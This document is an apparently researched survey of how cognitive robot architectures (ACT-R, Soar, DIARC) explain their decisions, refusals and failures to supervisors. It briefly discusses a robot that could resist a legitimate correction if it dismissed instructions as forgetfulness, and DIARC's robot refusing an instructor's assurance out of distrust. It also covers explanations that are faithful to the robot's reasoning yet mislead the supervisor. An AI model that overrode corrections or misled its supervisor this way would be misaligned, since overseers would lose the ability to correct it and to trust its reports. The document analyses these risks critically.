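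Suppose this is the memory that the mug belongs to Ravenna, but nine seconds ago someone told the robot that Ravenna had given it to Sam. The robot has used the new memory only once, so its activation is ln 0.33, or about −1.10. If both memories match the robot's request and s is again 0.5, the robot retrieves the outdated one about three times in four. It then leaves the mug alone and can truthfully explain that it remembered the mug was Ravenna's.

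This explanation passes the removal test, since deleting the old memory would change the decision. But it omits that the old and new memories competed, and that the robot recalled the old one because it had used it more often and more recently. Without this information, a supervisor would probably conclude that the robot had missed the correction. She might repeat the correction, which would help because repetition raises the new memory's activation, but the old memory also becomes stronger each time the robot recalls it.

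Anderson and colleagues explain human memory with the same division. People can retrieve and inspect a fact, but activation affects them only implicitly, by making the fact easier or harder to recall. Someone who remembers that a mug is Ravenna's usually cannot say why that fact came to mind before another. Reproducing this limit on self-knowledge makes ACT-R a better model of people, but it does not help a robot's supervisor.

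### What the robot can tell about itself

An engineer with a complete log could work out these fuller answers, but the robot's own rules could not, because Laird's "wall" hides utility and activation from them, as it does in Soar. The agent can test only simple reports on its processing, such as whether a memory retrieval is busy, has succeeded or has failed, and ACT-R provides no such report on how rules are selected. A rule written to answer "Why the plate?" could cite the robot's goal and the objects on the table, but it could not check whether the mug rule had also matched or how the two utilities compared. Any reason the developer made it give for preferring the plate would be a guess.

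Soar agents have slightly more to go on, because an impasse at least tells them that their knowledge did not settle the choice.

Laird asks whether the separation has to be so strict. He thinks letting rules change metadata would interfere with the processes that calculate it, but he suggests that rules could be allowed to test it. For example, the activation of a retrieved memory could indicate how confident the agent should be in it, provided the agent knew how to interpret the number. In the mug example, however, the robot would be more confident in the outdated fact than in the correction, because activation measures use rather than truth.

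A later paper, *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025), would give every module, including procedural memory, a buffer that reports its current state. These reports might include confidence in a result or the feeling that an answer is available but out of reach. The agent would also have an episodic memory of its past reasoning and a way to imagine other situations without confusing them with the real one. The paper lists self-explanation among the abilities these changes should support. ACT-R currently has no separate episodic memory, and its developers have to mark imagined situations by hand.

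The paper illustrates the proposal with a robot that opens and closes the refrigerator door for every leftover it puts away. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls what it did, detects that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns to leave the door open while items remain. The same memory would let it describe the steps it took. It could not inspect its rules or their utilities, because the proposal deliberately keeps long-term memories closed. The paper offers a framework and examples but no experiment testing how accurate such self-explanations would be.

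Dong's *The observable mind* takes a simpler approach with LIDA, another cognitive architecture. The agent can describe whatever currently has its attention, which LIDA calls its conscious content. If the agent reports that it is thirsty while reaching for a glass of water, the listener can infer that thirst caused the movement. That inference is reasonable, but the agent has not checked it. The description also leaves out the activation values that help determine which content and which action LIDA selects.

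The agent's rules can't read these numbers, but developers can record them with separate software. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, point out that an ACT-R model's next choice depends only on its current knowledge, buffers and parameters. A tool with access to all of these could show a supervisor, for example, that the robot had an 80% chance of taking the mug and a 20% chance of taking the plate. To reproduce the actual choice, it would also need the random numbers from that run.

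### How practice removes reasons from the trace

ACT-R also changes its rules through practice. A mechanism called production compilation tries to merge two rules that fire one after the other into a single rule with the same effect. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first, one rule retrieves the answer from declarative memory and another types it. The merged rule types 7 as soon as the person reads "vanilla", without retrieving the answer from memory.

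ACT-R does not merge two rules if the second has to wait for something the first requested from the outside world. For instance, a rule that starts to read a word cannot merge with one that acts on the word's meaning. Otherwise, as Anderson and colleagues put it, the model would be "hallucinating" the word. The agent also does not decide when to learn. In *Proceduralization in ACT-R* (2000), Taatgen objected to an earlier mechanism because it implied that people deliberately control which rules they acquire.

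Soar can use a learned rule immediately, but in ACT-R the merged rule takes over gradually. Its utility starts low and rises each time the same two rules fire in sequence and ACT-R creates the merged rule again. In the 2004 version, each repetition closed about 5% of the remaining gap between the new rule's estimated chance of success and the old rule's, so closing half the gap would take about 14 repetitions. This delay keeps the robot from relying on a single unusual experience.

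Suppose the robot often retrieves the fact that a particular mug belongs to Ravenna and therefore leaves the mug alone. Production compilation can turn this into a rule to leave that mug alone whenever the robot sees it while clearing the table. The robot behaves as before, but deleting the fact about ownership would no longer change its decision. "Because it is Ravenna's" now explains only how the robot acquired the rule, not what produced the decision.

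During the transition, the old and new rules compete. The robot may leave the mug one time because it remembers who owns it, and the next time out of habit. If a supervisor tells it that the mug now belongs to Sam, the correction may work only some of the time. She could see which rule fired each time by checking a log.

Instructions can disappear from the trace in the same way. Anderson and colleagues built a model of a naval radar operator who identifies unknown aircraft. The model stores its instructions as facts, and general-purpose rules retrieve and follow them one by one. With practice, production compilation replaces these steps with rules that do the task directly. The project's long-term goal was to coach human operators while they worked, a purpose that sets ACT-R apart from most robot software.

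### Modelling the supervisor

ACT-R's forgetting and noise make a robot's decisions harder to explain, but they can help the robot predict what a person will do. Supervisors forget instructions, lose their place after interruptions and act on outdated information. Software built on the assumption that they have perfect memory cannot predict these errors.

Trafton and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed ACT-R/E, a version of ACT-R for robots. In standard ACT-R, the visible world is limited to a computer screen. ACT-R/E adds reasoning about three-dimensional space, works with outside vision systems and can control a robot's body. Trafton and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to cases where a robot needs the fastest or most accurate answer. A conventional mapping program would navigate better, for example, but it would not help explain why people systematically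 believe they are closer to landmarks than they are.

One of their models predicts when people will forget what they were doing. It assumes that a person makes a mental note of each step in a task and, after an interruption, tries to retrieve the most active note. Retrieval may fail because a note's activation falls during the interruption. By the activation formula, a 60-second interruption would lower the activation of the memory that the robot used 4 and 16 seconds ago from −0.29 to about −1.43. On ACT-R's usual assumptions, retrieving it would then take about three times as long.

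To test the model, Trafton and colleagues had 39 people memorise a story like a soap opera and retell it to a listener or a camera, and interrupted half of them partway through. The model came within 3% of the number of times people needed help to resume, and it reproduced their tendency to go back and repeat part of the story instead of skipping ahead.

The researchers then replaced the listener with a robot and recruited 22 new people. For 11 of them, the robot used the model and repeated the storyteller's last words when the model predicted that she had forgotten her place. It helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms. For the other 11, the robot offered no help. The researchers later ran the model on this second group's data and found that it would have helped over 70% of those who needed it and nobody who did not. People found the helpful robot more natural and more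 useful. With only 11 people in each group, these percentages may be based on only a few cases. It is still encouraging that the model worked for people with an average age of 42, when the women in the original study averaged 20.

A second model is meant to explain why a teammate did something unexpected. In one scenario, a robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area next, then receive new orders to go west. The person heads south anyway. The robot simulates what she would do under different beliefs, using its own rules in place of hers. It finds that someone who remembered only the old orders would go south, so it reminds her that the orders have changed.

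Thirty-five people watched videos of this robot and of two others, and rated all three on a scale of up to 7:

| How the robot responded to an unexpected action | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the likely mistaken belief and corrected it | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Pointed out any difference from what it expected | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Followed the person without question | 2.81 | 3.28 |

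The first two robots could both alert the person to a mistake, so the gap between their ratings suggests that viewers valued the robot's understanding of the reason. But the viewers only watched scripted videos. The study did not measure whether the robot's explanations would be correct for people who made their own mistakes or help a team do its job.

A wrong explanation could cause trouble if the person is the robot's supervisor. She may be heading south because she has received an even newer order, but the robot can only consider beliefs that its model includes. Reminding her of the order to go west would waste only a few seconds, but if the robot's developers let it disregard instructions that it attributes to forgetfulness, it could resist a legitimate correction.

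A model of the average person may also be wrong about a particular supervisor. Stocco and colleagues describe a study of three ACT-R models of how people parse sentences. One model best fitted the group's combined data, but another consistently fitted the individuals better. They recommend fitting a model to each person, and mention "cognitive twins", models that stand in for a single individual.

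Such a model can also suggest how someone made a choice. Stocco and colleagues compared two models of a task in which people chose between "more" and "less" 64 times and received rewards and punishments. One model chose by remembering earlier outcomes, and the other used rules whose utilities changed with experience. For one participant, the utility model had a 99.6% probability of being the better explanation, assuming that both models were equally likely at the outset and that one of them was right. Another participant tended to repeat a choice after losing and change it after winning. The memory model explained this person's choices poorly, even with its best settings.

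*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) uses ACT-R to model how people make decisions while cooperating with an AI agent in the game PigChase. The most useful model for a robot's supervisor would predict when she is likely to approve a bad plan or overlook a warning. It would have to be fitted to her own decisions, because the storytelling study measured only whether people remembered where they had stopped.

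## How DIARC gives reasons for refusing or failing

When a DIARC robot refuses an instruction or fails to carry it out, it can say which condition failed. Because the condition is a logical statement rather than a number like ACT-R's utility, the explanation can come directly from the reasoning that stopped the robot. This makes the explanation faithful to that reasoning, but it still depends on what people have told the robot about itself and its surroundings.

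### From a sentence to an action

The parts of DIARC that matter most for explanation are language understanding, the belief store, the goal manager and the action scripts. The language components use a dictionary of each word's grammar and meaning to convert speech into logical statements, and they turn statements back into English when the robot replies. The belief store holds facts and rules for inferring more facts. According to Scheutz and colleagues, it also keeps a history of the statements that pass through it. The goal manager receives a desired outcome, finds an action that should achieve it, and oversees that action until it ends.

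Each step of an action script is either another script or a primitive action, such as grasping an object, that one of the robot's components provides. The goal manager checks a script's conditions by starting observers, such as a visual check that the mug is in the robot's hand. If no observer exists for a condition, the goal manager relies on what the robot already believes. A supervisor who hears that a condition failed may therefore need to ask whether the robot observed this.

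Some of DIARC's choices depend on numbers. The goal manager ranks competing goals by their urgency, their expected utility and a running measure of how well the robot's components are doing. A full explanation of why the robot fetched a tool before clearing the table would include numbers like these, as it would in ACT-R. The developers' work on explanation, however, mostly concerns why the robot did not do as it was told.

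### Four checks on an instruction

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz presented an early version of DIARC's mechanism for rejecting instructions and explaining why. In 2022, Scheutz and colleagues described a version in which the robot makes four checks in order, and they demonstrated each check with a short dialogue.

| Check | Question | Instruction | Reason the robot gave |
|---|---|---|---|
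| Authorization | May this person give this order? | Hand over the mug | The mug is Ravenna's, and the robot needs her permission |
| Capability | Does the robot know how to do it, and can it do it here and now? | Do a squat | It does not know how to crouch down |
| Obligation or permission | Must the robot obey this person now, or may it? | Walk backward | It has no rear sensors |
| Conformity with norms | Would acting, or failing to act, break a rule or cause harm? | Let go of a knife | Letting go is unsafe |

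Most checks go from the general to the particular. For instance, a traffic guard may tell the robot to wait before it crosses the road, but has no wider authority over it. A robot waiter that knows how to serve coffee but often drops cups should not agree to serve it.

The robot refuses at the first check that fails, so the listener may learn about only one obstacle at a time. In the third dialogue, the robot may walk backward if it has rear sensors or believes the area behind it is safe. It meets neither condition but mentions only the sensors, because Scheutz and colleagues want it to give just the most important reason. When the instructor assures it that the area is safe, the robot refuses to believe this "because I do not trust you" and stays where it is. If the first answer had mentioned both conditions and whose word the robot would accept, the instructor could have fetched a trusted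 colleague straight away.

Scheutz and colleagues warn that such a detailed explanation could tell a stranger whom the robot trusts, and the stranger could then try to impersonate that person. They also suggest a gentler wording, in which the robot says it can accept facts only from certain people. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that it matters how a robot phrases a refusal. In earlier experiments at Tufts, where a hidden person controlled the robot, people were open to robots rejecting their commands, especially when the robot gave a reason.

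### Ravenna's mug

The example of Ravenna's mug comes from the first dialogue. A person asks for the mug, and the language components translate the request into

want(human, did(self, give(self, human, mug)))

which means that the person wants the robot to have given her the mug. The belief store contains the fact belongsTo(mug, ravenna) and a rule, which in simplified notation reads

belongsTo(object, owner) AND NOT past(permitted(owner, use(object))) → NOT isProper(use(object))

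It is improper to use someone's property without the owner's permission. The robot has a record that the mug is Ravenna's but no record of her permission, so it infers that using the mug would be improper. The action script for giving has a precondition that using the object must be proper. That precondition fails, so the robot concludes that it may not hand over the mug.

The language components express this conclusion as "I should not give you the mug". DIARC gives the reason by turning the two conditions of the rule that blocked the action into "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission". Nobody wrote this explanation in advance, and it passes the removal test. The listener can also work out from it what to do next, because a record of Ravenna's permission would stop the rule from applying.

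The same rule forbids the robot to pick up the mug or move it in any other way. That would be inconvenient if Ravenna's colleagues wanted the table cleared, but they would at least find out which rule to change.

### The robot that could not squat

In the second dialogue, someone asks a robot with wheels and no legs whether it can do a squat. The question could be about the robot's abilities or a polite request to squat now, and the language components produce a logical form for each reading. Because the robot has no definition of a squat, it doesn't have to choose between the readings, and it answers that it doesn't know how to do one.

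The instructor then teaches the robot to squat in four steps: raise its arms, crouch down, stand up and lower its arms. The robot stores these steps as a new action script. When the instructor asks for a squat again, the robot finds no statement in its belief store that it can squat, so it checks whether it can perform each step of the script in turn. It finds nothing for crouching and replies, "I cannot do a squat because I do not know how to crouch down."

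This answer is faithful to the robot's reasoning, because the search stopped at crouching when it found no entry for it. But it misleads the listener, whose natural response is to teach the robot to crouch, since teaching has just removed its first objection. No lesson will help, because the robot has no legs. If the instructor explained crouching using only movements the robot already knows, such as lowering its arms and looking down, the robot would find every step possible. It might then agree to squat but do something else.

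Scheutz and colleagues point out that the robot would have given the right reason, that it cannot crouch down, if its belief store had contained the statement that it is not capable of crouching. But a developer would have to anticipate the question, and there are many things a wheeled robot cannot do. A more general remedy would be to store a description of the robot's body and a rule that crouching requires legs. The robot could also answer more cautiously, saying that it has no instructions for crouching and does not know whether its body could do it.

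An earlier list of checks by Briggs and Scheutz had one condition for knowledge ("Do I know how to do X?") and another for physical capacity, according to Big Think's *Teaching Robots the Most Powerful Word in the English Language*. Separating them does not solve the problem, however, because the robot can check its physical capacity only if somebody has given it the relevant facts.

DIARC also describes missing facts inconsistently. When the robot found no statement that it could crouch, it said it did not know. When it found no statement that it had rear sensors, it said it had none. That happened to be true, but a robot with working rear sensors would say the same if its developers had forgotten to list them.

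### Harm by rule and harm by resemblance

In the last dialogue, the robot is holding a knife. The instructor tells it to raise its arms, and it does, because none of its rules gives it a reason to refuse. The instructor then tells it to release the knife. Under one rule, releasing a knife with raised arms could harm a person standing in front of the robot. Under a second rule, any action that could cause harm is unsafe. The robot refuses "because releasing it is unsafe", and would mention the possible harm only if someone asked why.

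Many people would have objected to the first order as well. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are very limited and cannot work out all the consequences of an instruction. They recommend that a robot tell its instructor when it has not had time to consider everything.

Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, proposed that DIARC check plans more flexibly, by comparing them with known situations. In their example, the robot intends to bring a knife to someone in a kitchen. The plan scores 0.4465 for similarity to a story in which someone strikes another person from behind with a baseball bat. It scores 0.4285 for a story about a surprise bouquet and 0.2910 for one about a cook who warns people while carrying a hot saucepan behind them. Because the closest match is an attack, the robot changes its plan and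 warns the person before approaching. The revised plan most resembles the saucepan story, which describes acceptable behaviour.

This check can cover situations nobody has written a rule for, but it is harder to explain. A faithful answer to "Why did you call out?" would be that walking up silently with a knife resembled an attack slightly more than a gift of flowers. If the two scores had been reversed, the robot would have approached without warning. A supervisor can read and correct the rule behind the refusal to drop the knife, but here she would have to examine the stories and the scoring method.

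### Which explanations help people fix a failure

In 2020, Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, tested how much a DIARC robot should say when it cannot complete a task. They distinguished four types of failure:

- The robot has no action script for something it needs to do.
- It has no obligation to obey this person.
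- A condition at the start of the script is false, such as a clear path ahead.
- Something goes wrong during the action, such as a motor that does not start.

The 2020 checks ran in a different order from the 2022 checks, which begin with the speaker's authority. If someone without authority requested a task that the robot had never learned, the 2020 version would report that the robot didn't know how to do it, while the 2022 version would report the lack of authority. Both reasons would be true, but they point to different remedies. The 2020 list also had no separate type for physical inability, so the robot without legs would again have reported that it lacked a script.

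One hundred people, recruited online, each watched four videos, one for each type of failure, in which someone told a robot to "prepare the product" and the robot explained why it couldn't. After each video, participants chose one of five remedies and rated how helpful the explanation was and how much they liked it. Each group of 25 heard explanations built on a single template. The table compares the other three templates with the first.

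| What the explanation contained | Example: the robot cannot prepare the product because... | Choice of remedy | Helpfulness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed step only | it cannot weigh it | – | – | – |
| Reason only | the scale is occupied | Better (p = .031) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Required step and reason | it must weigh it, but the scale is occupied | Better (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) | Borderline (p = .053) |
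| Required step, failed step and reason | it must weigh it and cannot, because the scale is occupied | Better (p = .004) | Higher (p = .002) | Higher (p = .021) |

People who heard no reason chose worse remedies. The template accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the number of correct choices. People who heard the two longer templates did not choose significantly better than those who heard the short one with a reason, though with 25 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest difference. People may have appreciated the extra words, because they rated only the longer explanations as significantly more helpful than the one without a reason.

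The options participants chose from make the result on remedies less surprising. For the occupied scale, they included clearing the scale, moving it closer, repairing the robot's vision and teaching the robot to weigh things. Anyone who heard only that the robot could not weigh the product had to guess, while anyone who heard "the scale is occupied" had almost been told the answer. A supervisor in a real workplace has no list of options and may have to look for the cause herself.

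The failures in the videos were also staged. Thielstrom and colleagues filmed a robot looking at a table and raising its hands before it stopped, then added DIARC-generated explanations as recorded speech with subtitles. Every reason in the study was meant to be true, so the results do not show whether people would notice a reason like the one in the squat dialogue. Someone who trusted that answer would probably have the robot learn how to crouch.

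Scheutz and colleagues cite this study to support leaving the possible harm out of the robot's refusal to release the knife. The study suggests that people can manage without every step of the reasoning, but the reasons that helped were specific, such as the occupied scale. "Unsafe" is too vague to show that someone has to step aside or have the robot lower its arms before it can safely release the knife.

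### Questions before, during and after a task

A supervisor who can question the robot depends less on its initial statement. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, extended DIARC so that people can ask about a task before, during and after it. They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot and a seven-step dance in which the robot raises and lowers its arms, looks left, right and forward, then raises and lowers its arms again.

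Before the dance, the instructor asks the robot whether it knows how to dance, how the dance is done and how likely it is to succeed. The robot lists the steps from its action script and puts its chance of success at 0.9. During the dance, the instructor tells the robot to pause, and it correctly names the current, previous and next steps. After the dance, it puts its chance of success at 0.91667.

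The answers about steps come from DIARC's action execution tree. For each goal, the tree records the steps, the objects or directions involved, whether each step succeeded and the justification for that result. Unlike Soar's preferences, the tree remains after the goal has ended, so an investigator would have a good record to start from. In the 2020 version, though, the robot could not yet use the tree to explain a failure afterwards. After a task, it could report only the new probability.

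That probability is less informative than its five decimal places suggest. The developers chose the initial 0.9. Frasca and colleagues give no formula for the update, but the new figure matches what one success would produce if the 0.9 were the success rate over five earlier attempts ((4.5 + 1) ÷ 6). If the robot has no figure for a whole task, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so seven steps at 0.98 each would give 0.87. A basic movement that it has never tried counts as 0.5, so a new dance of seven such movements would get a probability of less than 1%, however easy they were.

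The figure also doesn't account for the robot's surroundings. Picking up an object is harder on a cluttered table than on an empty one, but the robot would give the same probability for both, as Frasca and colleagues acknowledge. The number doesn't change while the robot works either, so halfway through the dance it would still report the chance of completing the whole dance. A supervisor deciding whether to approve an action wants to know how likely it is to succeed this time, and she could easily mistake this figure for that probability.

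### Introspection and metacognition

Scheutz and colleagues claim that DIARC, unlike other cognitive architectures, has mechanisms for "deep architectural introspection", meaning that the software can examine the robot's own components, goals and actions. The robot's search through its squat script was introspection in this sense. DIARC requires every component to make its internal state available, so the goal manager can identify which primitive actions the robot has, and other processes can detect a faulty component. *Reflection and Reasoning Mechanisms for Failure Detection and Recovery*, by Scheutz and Kramer, describes an early version that used explicit knowledge of how the components depend on one another.

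Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, object that DIARC "currently lacks explicit metacognition". Most of them work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where they develop a rival architecture called OntoAgent. For them, metacognitive self-monitoring means that before the agent issues any command, it compares what a plan requires with what it currently knows and plans how to obtain whatever is missing. In their example, a mechanic asks a robot to fetch a new thermostat. The robot finds that it does not know some of the thermostat's features, so it asks him about them before it begins to search.

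DIARC checks an action's preconditions before starting it, and its observers can look for missing information. In the refusal dialogues, however, the robot only reports what is missing and leaves the person to decide what to do next. Frasca and colleagues mention asking someone for help only as a possible extension. If metacognition includes acting to fill a gap in one's own knowledge, DIARC had at most part of it in these demonstrations.

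Members of the Rensselaer group have also used "metacognition" more broadly. In *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025) use it for both introspection and "mindreading", or understanding what teammates know, intend and prefer. They also include estimating how much confidence a decision deserves when the input is vague or incomplete, and whether that is enough to act on. DIARC's record of whom to trust is a small step towards modelling other people. Its success probabilities describe how often an action works, not how far the robot should trust its own reasoning.

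The evidence for the objection is thin. Oruganti and colleagues cite *OntoAgent* (English and Nirenburg, 2020), but English and Nirenburg only list DIARC among comparable systems and state that they have no space for a fundamental comparison. The experiment by Oruganti and colleagues compared OntoAgent with language models and did not include DIARC.

The second part of their objection, that DIARC lacks a formal model of the world for systematic diagnosis, is stronger. OntoAgent has such a model, and used the causes stored in it to suggest that an overheating engine might have a blocked pipe or a broken thermostat. With a model that linked crouching to legs, the squatting robot could have given the right reason for its refusal. Whether OntoAgent would do better in that case depends on what its developers have encoded about its body, and neither group has reported such a test.

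## How sensor data become symbols and how explanations go wrong there

When a DIARC robot refuses to hand over a mug because it belongs to Ravenna, the explanation relies on an unstated link between the symbol "mug" in the robot's belief store and a particular object in front of its camera. If that link is wrong, the robot can reason correctly, report its reasoning faithfully and still tell its supervisor something false.

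### What a symbol refers to

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a program's symbols could have meaning for the program itself, not only for the people who read them. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

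The standard reply was that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. Comparing images is enough to judge whether two horses look alike, but identifying something as a horse requires a detector for the features that separate horses from everything people might confuse with them. The symbol "horse" is then a name for whatever the detector picks out. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn those features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he criticized only symbolic AI and was hopeful that combining it with neural networks would solve the problem.

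Many robots now get their symbols from trained detectors, much as Harnad proposed. However, he did not want a separate symbolic module with sensors plugged into it, which is roughly how Soar and ACT-R robots work. Whether their symbols have meaning in his sense matters less to a supervisor than the fact that "mug" in a robot's rules covers whatever the detector labels as a mug. If the detector also labels small flowerpots as mugs, a rule about mugs will apply to those flowerpots, and nobody could discover this by reading the rule.

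### Keeping a symbol on the same object

Anchoring is a narrower engineering task. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defines it as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts of the same physical object. Anchoring covers symbols for individual objects, such as cup-1, but not general properties such as "blue". The robot has to find the object that fits a description, track it as new images arrive and reacquire it after losing sight of it.

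In *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a data structure called an anchor, which holds the symbol for an object, the latest sensor data from the object and the best current estimates of its properties. In their example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols a corridor and records two similar green garbage cans, one of which smells of ethanol. The anchor keeps the smell while the robot updates the can's appearance and position. If the robot repeatedly fails to see an object where it expects one, a "life" value in the anchor decreases and the robot eventually deletes the anchor. If someone swapped the two cans while the robot was away, the robot would probably attribute the ethanol to the wrong can until it smelled them again.

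In *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, Mininger and Laird (2019) distinguish five anchoring errors. The last column of the table adds invented examples of what a robot clearing a table might tell its supervisor after each error.

| Error | What goes wrong | A possible false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor | Sensor noise produces a symbol for an object that does not exist | "I stopped because a mug is in the way", at an empty table |
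| Missing anchor | A known object has no symbol, perhaps because something hides it | "I have finished because the table is clear", with a mug behind the jug |
| Misidentified anchor | A known object gets a new symbol | "I took this mug because it has no owner", when Ravenna's name is attached to the old symbol |
| Merged anchor | Several objects share one symbol | "I brought the only plate", from a stack of two |
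| Fragmented anchor | One object has several symbols | "I left the second mug", meaning the handle of the first |

Their system cannot detect a sixth kind of error, in which the tracking software swaps the symbols of two objects. Suppose the software swaps the symbols for Ravenna's mug and Sam's mug. The robot hands over Ravenna's mug and explains that it belongs to Sam, who gave permission. The trace shows no error, and deleting Sam's permission would have changed the decision, so the explanation passes the removal test for faithfulness.

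### Three routes from sensor to symbol

In Soar, an object's labels, such as "red" and "cube", go into working memory, while its position and size go into the Spatial Visual System, which holds a geometric model of the scene. Geometry is hard to calculate with rules alone, so the agent uses filters, queries that extract particular facts from the model. A filter can return the distance between two objects, whether they intersect or how much of one is hidden. Laird's examples are an object's height of 34 inches and the relation "to the left of". The agent can also add imaginary objects to the model, for instance to test whether a vehicle would hit something on a planned path.

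Soar robots discard information at several points along this route. In Mininger and Laird's robot, the vision software can propose several colours for an object, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the agent adopts the colour with the highest confidence. If red scores 0.51 and orange 0.49, later rules match only "red". The model also represents each object as a box, so two objects may appear to intersect when only the empty corners of their boxes do. Finally, rules replace measurements with facts, so Laird's 8-inch rule for picking up objects produces the same fact at 2 inches as at 7.9. This loss is the easiest to investigate, because the cut-off appears in a rule that people can read.

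An ACT-R model takes in a scene piece by piece. One request returns a location that fits a description, such as "something red". A second request moves attention there and places a description of the object in a buffer. In ACT-R/E, the robot version, outside vision systems supply the objects. The rules receive the description without the image behind it or the labels that the vision software rejected, and they receive nothing about objects that the model never attended to. Trafton and colleagues want robots to use ACT-R/E to predict, among other things, that a person cannot see everything the robot sees. A supervisor may also see objects that the model did not attend to. If she sees a second mug on the table but no rule directed attention to it, the trace will contain no reason for leaving it there.

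DIARC's vision component gives the other components a list of the statements it can check, such as red(X), mug(X) or on(X,Y). According to Scheutz and colleagues, it assembles a series of processors when it receives a request for a red mug. Detectors separate candidate objects from the background, validators test their colour and category, and trackers follow only the candidates that pass every test. "I cannot find a red mug" could therefore mean that the table is empty, or that a red mug looked brown in poor light.

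When a person makes a request, DIARC also has to work out which objects she means (reference resolution). It estimates the probability that each known object fits the description, and drops combinations of objects that fall below a threshold. If nothing fits "the mug on the tray" well enough, it can try to match just the mug or just the tray, and create a new symbol for the other. This lets people tell the robot about things it has not seen yet, but a symbol may then stand for an object that no sensor has detected. If several objects fit about equally well, the robot can ask which one the person means.

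### A false fact with a score of 0.62

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to carry a tray along a corridor to the kitchen. A detector processes the image from its front camera and gives "path clear" a score of 0.62. The developers have set the threshold at 0.6, so the software adds clear(corridor) to working memory, but a transparent plastic crate is blocking the way. Under one of its rules, the robot drives forward if it has a delivery to make and the corridor is clear. Both conditions match, and the robot drives into the crate.

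The supervisor opens the trace and reads:

- Goal: deliver(tray, kitchen)
- Fact: clear(corridor)
- Rule: if there is a delivery to make and the corridor is clear, drive forward
- Action: drive forward

This explanation is faithful, because the robot would have stayed where it was without clear(corridor). But it is wrong about the world, and a reader cannot tell this from the trace, which would have contained the same four lines if the score had been 0.99. With a score of 0.59, the robot would have waited.

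To find the error, she needs a record of how the fact arose:

| Record | Value in the example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold | 0.62 and 0.60 | The fact only just passed |
| Image | A frame with the faint edges of a crate | The path was already blocked |
| Time | Image taken at 14:03:05, movement started at 14:03:07 | The robot acted on a reading that was two seconds old |
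| Source | Front camera and path detector, with no laser reading | Which component to test, and which sensor could have disagreed |

The score alone would not show that the fact was false, because if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, 62 of every 100 such readings are correct. Here the image shows that it was false, but without the time she could not have ruled out that someone had put the crate there afterwards. The repair also depends on the cause. A detector that overlooks transparent plastic needs better training, while a robot that acts on old images needs to look again before it moves. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have prevented this collision, but would also stop the robot in many clear corridors.

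### Does transparency end at perception?

Critics of symbolic robots can use such cases to argue that a symbolic explanation does not cover perception, where many of the robot's errors begin. The explanation traces a decision back to facts, but the facts about the robot's surroundings come from perception, which usually relies on statistical methods or neural networks whose workings people cannot read. The explanation's clear logic may therefore give the supervisor too much confidence in those facts.

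*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that arranges objects on a table and answers questions by tracing each belief back through the rules that support it. Its vision software works with probabilities, but the reasoning program treats high-probability observations as certain. In a simulated scene, someone asks why the robot did not pick up a white block at the start. The trace ends with "Because I observed the green can on the white block at step 0." The robot has no further answer if the person asks why she should believe that observation.

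Mota and Sridharan tested the system on 20 arrangements of real objects, with 100 plans and 400 questions. Once the robot had learned some rules that the researchers had removed, its answers about beliefs scored 100% for both precision and recall, meaning that they contained all the expected statements and no others. Yet the robot misjudged spatial relations about 15% of the time. This is possible because the scores mainly measure whether an answer cites the relevant statements, and a robot can correctly cite the observation behind its belief even if that observation is wrong.

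The system can withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicts it, and Mota and Sridharan say it can recover from errors caused by noisy sensors and low thresholds. In the corridor, though, the system might not get any contradictory evidence until the collision.

A trace made only of rules and facts cannot be used to check whether its observations were correct, but designers can partly choose where readable reasoning begins. Mininger and Laird moved some of the work of perception into Soar's rules. Their agent keeps two sets of anchors, one from the tracking software and one for what it currently believes, and rules continually compare them. If a mug disappears from the first set, the agent checks whether something is blocking the view. If more than 20% of the mug would be hidden, the agent keeps believing that the mug is there. If a new object overlaps the missing one's position by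 more than half and has no conflicting properties, the agent concludes that they are the same object and corrects the symbol.

To test this, they gave a robot arm six foam blocks and asked it to find a particular one, such as the heaviest. The robot could learn a block's simulated weight only by moving it to a scale, and it had to weigh the block again if it lost track of which one it was. After a first search and five random moves, they repeated the request and counted the robot's moves. One move was ideal, and more than thirty counted as failure. An agent that relied entirely on the tracking software failed even with every block in plain view, because the arm hid each block while moving it. An agent that reported its own movements to the tracking software succeeded in that setting but struggled when the blocks were stacked. The complete agent did well in all four settings, including one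 where the vision system often mistook two blocks of the same colour for a single block.

These averages cover only four runs and count moves rather than anchoring errors. Still, the corrections clearly helped, and because rules make them, a developer could trace them like any other Soar decision. They also introduce new errors. If someone takes the mug from behind the jug, the robot will continue to treat it as present until it gets a clear view. A supervisor who could read that the robot had inferred the mug's presence rather than seen it would know to check. The thresholds are also set by hand, and the comparison still starts from labels and boxes from the vision software.

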